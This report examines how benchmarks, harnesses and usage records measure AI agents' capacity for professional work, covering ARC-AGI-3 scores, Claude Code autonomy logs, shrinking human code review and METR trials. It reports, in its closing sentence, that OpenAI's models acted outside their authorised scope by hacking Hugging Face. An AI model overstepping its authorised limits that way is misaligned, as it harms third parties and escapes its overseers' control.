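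Epoch AI ran a smaller test of six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate its jobs. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither these two newer models nor the other four she tested met the standard for an Epoch employee.

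Fable 5.1 and Astra average 65% on Epoch's tasks but complete about a fifth of the freelance projects. Both scores can be right because only Epoch's gives credit for unfinished work.

Even a strict score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gives an agent eight attempts at each of 480 professional tasks, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. It reports the agent's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), the share of tasks it solves at least once in eight attempts, and the share it solves all eight times. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt and one that always solves the same half of the tasks would both have a pass@1 of 50%. But the first would solve 99.6% of the tasks at least once and only 0.4% all eight times, while the second would solve 50% by both measures. A firm could plan its work around the second agent much more easily.

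### One bathroom under four rules

One of the freelance projects shows how much the scoring rule matters. The client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface materials.

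Suppose an agent delivers an accurate floor plan and good furniture layouts, along with a picture of this kind. Only the Remote Labor Index contains the project, so the other results in the table are estimates of what would happen if the same rules applied.

| Test | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the whole delivery | Fail, once a reviewer opens the 3D model |
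| GDPval | An expert prefers it to a professional's work | Possibly a win, if the expert judges by the picture |
| Agents' Last Exam | A program gives credit for each part, and only full marks pass | Perhaps 0.8, which is not a pass |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every listed criterion | Fail only if a criterion covers the 3D model |

Comparing the agent's work with a professional's also doesn't show whether a client would accept it. If the professional's bathroom is poor too, the agent can win with work that no client would pay for. It can also lose with usable work because the professional's pictures are nicer.

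The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers and found that it accepted too much of the new models' work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. To catch the false picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shape, which the agents also find hard. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

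Task length is less likely to explain the differences between tests. The freelance projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, but the Center found that agents' success on the projects did not fall as the human time increased. Agents can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. METR's curve therefore doesn't fit this mixture of work, though it describes software tasks fairly well.

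File types probably matter more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as mostly writing, web searches and administration, whereas projects in their own Remote Labor Index often produce a video, a sound file or a 3D model. They also left out back-end development (the server side of software) because reviewers could not easily judge it in a web browser. This excluded some of the work that agents do best, so an agent could score low on the index and still be very good at software.

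All of the larger tests give the agent the information it needs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. Supplying the information could have a large effect on scores, since clearer requests improved the agents' results in Buildrix far more than a change of model did.

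### Games without instructions

Professional tasks mostly resemble work in training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a system adapts to something unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which ARC Prize published on the same day. The games were the same, but the harnesses were not:

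- The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the Provider Adapter, how long the model reasoned made little difference to its score. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

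OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compact its record. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should manage with its own visible notes, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. It now reports both scores.

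ARC Prize is right about comparisons. Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that it printed this comparison too. Similarly, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, although the model's official score is 30.16%. Nobody seems to have verified the claim.

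The 99.9% figure is more relevant to someone deciding what to hand over to an AI system, because a client always uses a model and a harness together. The two extra features are general kinds of memory that contain no hints about the games. The harness also changed results in coding tests, but rarely by this much. Compaction is part of the better set-up here, even though agents whose sessions included summaries did very badly in SWE-Marathon.

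Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at its highest effort, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The result supports one important part of the generalist view, that a current system can work out an unfamiliar goal without help.

Astra's results on the ARC Prize games are weaker evidence about professional work. ARC Prize states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra can discover a game's rule by pressing a button and watching what happens, but it cannot learn the guesthouse owner's refund policy that way. Astra also fails about four out of five freelance projects.

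### Whether the other skills come from code

Agents often make floor plans and animations by writing a program that produces the file. If most of their success outside software comes from this method, their breadth depends on one skill, programming, and they should do badly at tasks where code is of little use.

Several results suggest this. Since July, the agents on the Remote Labor Index have run in Claude Code and Codex, which their developers built for programming, with a tool for operating other software by mouse and keyboard. At the launch, GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands and two when it controlled the screen, though these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. In one additional ARC-AGI-3 set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third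 to predict where the patrols would go.

Ethan Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2 a wider range of jobs before its release and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The model made a short film from a single request, using only code. It also turned a small keyboard with coloured lights into a game console by reading the code of the two apps that control it. When Mollick told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, but his definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. The examples are also single demonstrations that he chose to publish, and launching a newsletter doesn't show that anyone will buy it.

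Other strengths seem less dependent on code. Astra had no way to run programs in the two main ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, although the shorthand in its notes looked a lot like code. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. They found that AI's ability had improved gradually and broadly instead of jumping in a few narrow areas, which would be surprising if only programming had improved. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the agents' successes included logos and sound effects. The agents had image, speech and video generators for such work, so in those cases they were partly managing more specialised AI tools.

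Robots may become another exception. Anthropic, the model's developer, says in its launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images better than most systems built for that purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also says the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in pre-release tests.

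An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same jobs with and without the ability to run code. Kulits and colleagues did something similar when they took away the tools for designing LEGO models, but the tests across professions don't include this comparison. I suspect current models can often understand a job and judge what it needs without code, but rely on code to produce files of professional quality.

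Depending on code would not by itself make an agent a specialist, since a client who needs a floor plan doesn't care whether someone drew it or programmed it. But that dependence would help predict where agents fail. Two of the Center for AI Safety's examples of work that agents still cannot do are transcribing music and testing a game as it runs. A program can write down notes or press buttons, but the work also requires hearing that a note is wrong or noticing that the game has stopped being fun.

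## What records of everyday use show

In most tests, an agent works on a task until it stops, but in ordinary work a person also decides how much to hand over, when to step in and whether to use the result. AI companies keep logs of those decisions, while employers and code-hosting sites have records of the output.

Over 70% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey reported using AI daily, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Neither figure shows whether users hand over whole projects or ask for one function at a time.

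### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from interactive Claude Code sessions to measure the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Builds such as the 11-day Bun port are therefore far from typical use.

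Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic argues that something other than ability must have been holding users back. It also notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes.

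Both arguments have weaknesses. Growth could also be smooth because users switch to new models gradually. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's five hours are human working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's working time. The agent that rebuilt gotree worked at least six times as fast as an engineer would. If an agent worked seven times as fast as an engineer, a 42-minute turn would cover 4.9 hours of human work, so the longest turns may already be close to METR's estimate.

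The 45-second median is better evidence that people hand over less than they could, but many of those turns are probably small requests that needed no more time. The logs also don't show why a developer divided a project into small requests. She may have learned that the agent fails at the whole project, or she may never have tried giving it the whole project.

Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every action.

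Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of the agent's own stops and 500,000 human interruptions. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
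| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In over a third of its stops, the agent left a choice of approach to the user, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making that kind of decision. The agent may have been able to make some of those choices well itself, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Questions alone don't count against the generalist view, but the corrections do, because in those cases a person noticed something the agent had missed.

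Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### A company that wanted twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

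The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines, so splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rise.

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. The study's main estimate is a 46% increase, based on comparing each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average increase after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also close to ideal for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

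Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with LoLBench, where agents had trouble with large existing systems, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may help explain the difference.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check, and the company passed much of the work to AI reviewers.

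| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Gwern predicted that owners would remove people from a process once people became its slowest part, and this company did so for nearly a third of its pull requests. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people still reviewed the other two-thirds. But on about half of all pull requests, a person approved the change without commenting, and those reviewers may have read the changes carefully or hardly at all.

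He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not follow AI-authored changes unusually often. Those measures would miss a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a booking site that fails only when two guests book at once. They call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Merging is a weaker sign of quality when people review less, particularly as METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests.

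Elsewhere, the decline in human review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%, though it had been only about 50% even before agents were in use.

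In popular open-source projects, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is lower.

None of these records shows who decided what each change should do. A company where AI writes 90% of the pull requests could be using autonomous generalists, or each of its engineers could be defining 44 small jobs a month and giving them to a tool.

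### More code, but not much more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. Adopting every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by about 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of *releases* (packaged versions users can install) rose by 30%.

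Those figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The 180% includes commits by agents that work alone, but the 30% leaves out any effect of such agents on releases, which Demirer and colleagues could not measure. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Amdahl's law explains how this can happen. Suppose a developer needs 50 hours to build a booking site like the guesthouse's. She spends 18 of them writing code and 32 talking to the owner, choosing a design, testing and putting the site online. If AI lets her write code 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180% increase, the writing takes 6.4 hours and the whole job 38.4. She can then build

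50 / 38.4 ≈ 1.30

times as many sites, a gain of 30%. If the code took no time at all, she would still need 32 hours per site, and the gain would be 56%. Writing code accounts for 36% of her time in this example, which is well within the range of 9% to 61% that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model in which code passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage, someone has to combine the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing it. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G and the effort at the next stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

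G′ = [θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can make up for a lack of effort. When σ is close to zero, extra code is nearly useless unless someone has time to deal with it. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3.

Autocomplete increased the lines of code by 228%, so G is 3.28 at the first stage. The formula gives a factor of 1.54 for the next stage, the number of files changed. Applying it at each later stage gives the third column below.

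| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase in the model | Measured increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting value) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The formula also gives an upper limit. With an unlimited supply of code, the number of files would grow by a factor of only 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After all five later stages, releases would grow by a factor of

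(1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.095

so even infinitely fast code writing would add less than 10% to releases, barely more than autocomplete already does.

The agents in the last column work while a developer watches. They raised releases by about 20%, twice that limit, probably because they also help at later stages, for example by preparing pull requests. The limit applies only while people do the later work at the same speed as before. This matters for the generalist view because the gain could be much larger if agents also took over review and release.

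The model is a simplification that does not account for the extra time developers can spend reviewing code when they spend less time writing it. The 30% may also understate how much users gain, because a release with three times as many new features still counts as one release. However, the pooled figure for supervised agents combines very different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error. The data also cover only public projects, not firms' internal software.

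Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow on the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not find them, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

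### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. People still cite this result against claims of large gains, but the tools used in the trial are now more than a year old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

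METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in just 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

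Omitting a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made it harder to record time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR now believes that recent models bring "material acceleration", but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

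A more accurate trial would show firms what the tools are worth, but not whether agents are generalists, because a simple tool can also make people much faster, as a crane does for builders. Recording which parts of a task the developer still had to do would be more informative.

### What AI companies report about their own work

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates AI involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

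Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and most of it was still at AL3. None had reached AL5, where an AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is some of the best evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of work. But "leads" still means that a person supervises and may do part of the task. The percentage also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and rates them. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which probably describe finished work better than the small corrections made along the way.

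Anthropic also benefits when its models appear capable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how people used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The new index avoids some of those problems by using work records instead of a survey, but Anthropic still produces the ratings itself.

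In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, too many for its staff to follow step by step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

Agents also acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. For example, OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This is evidence that agents can act independently, not that they can carry out a project competently.
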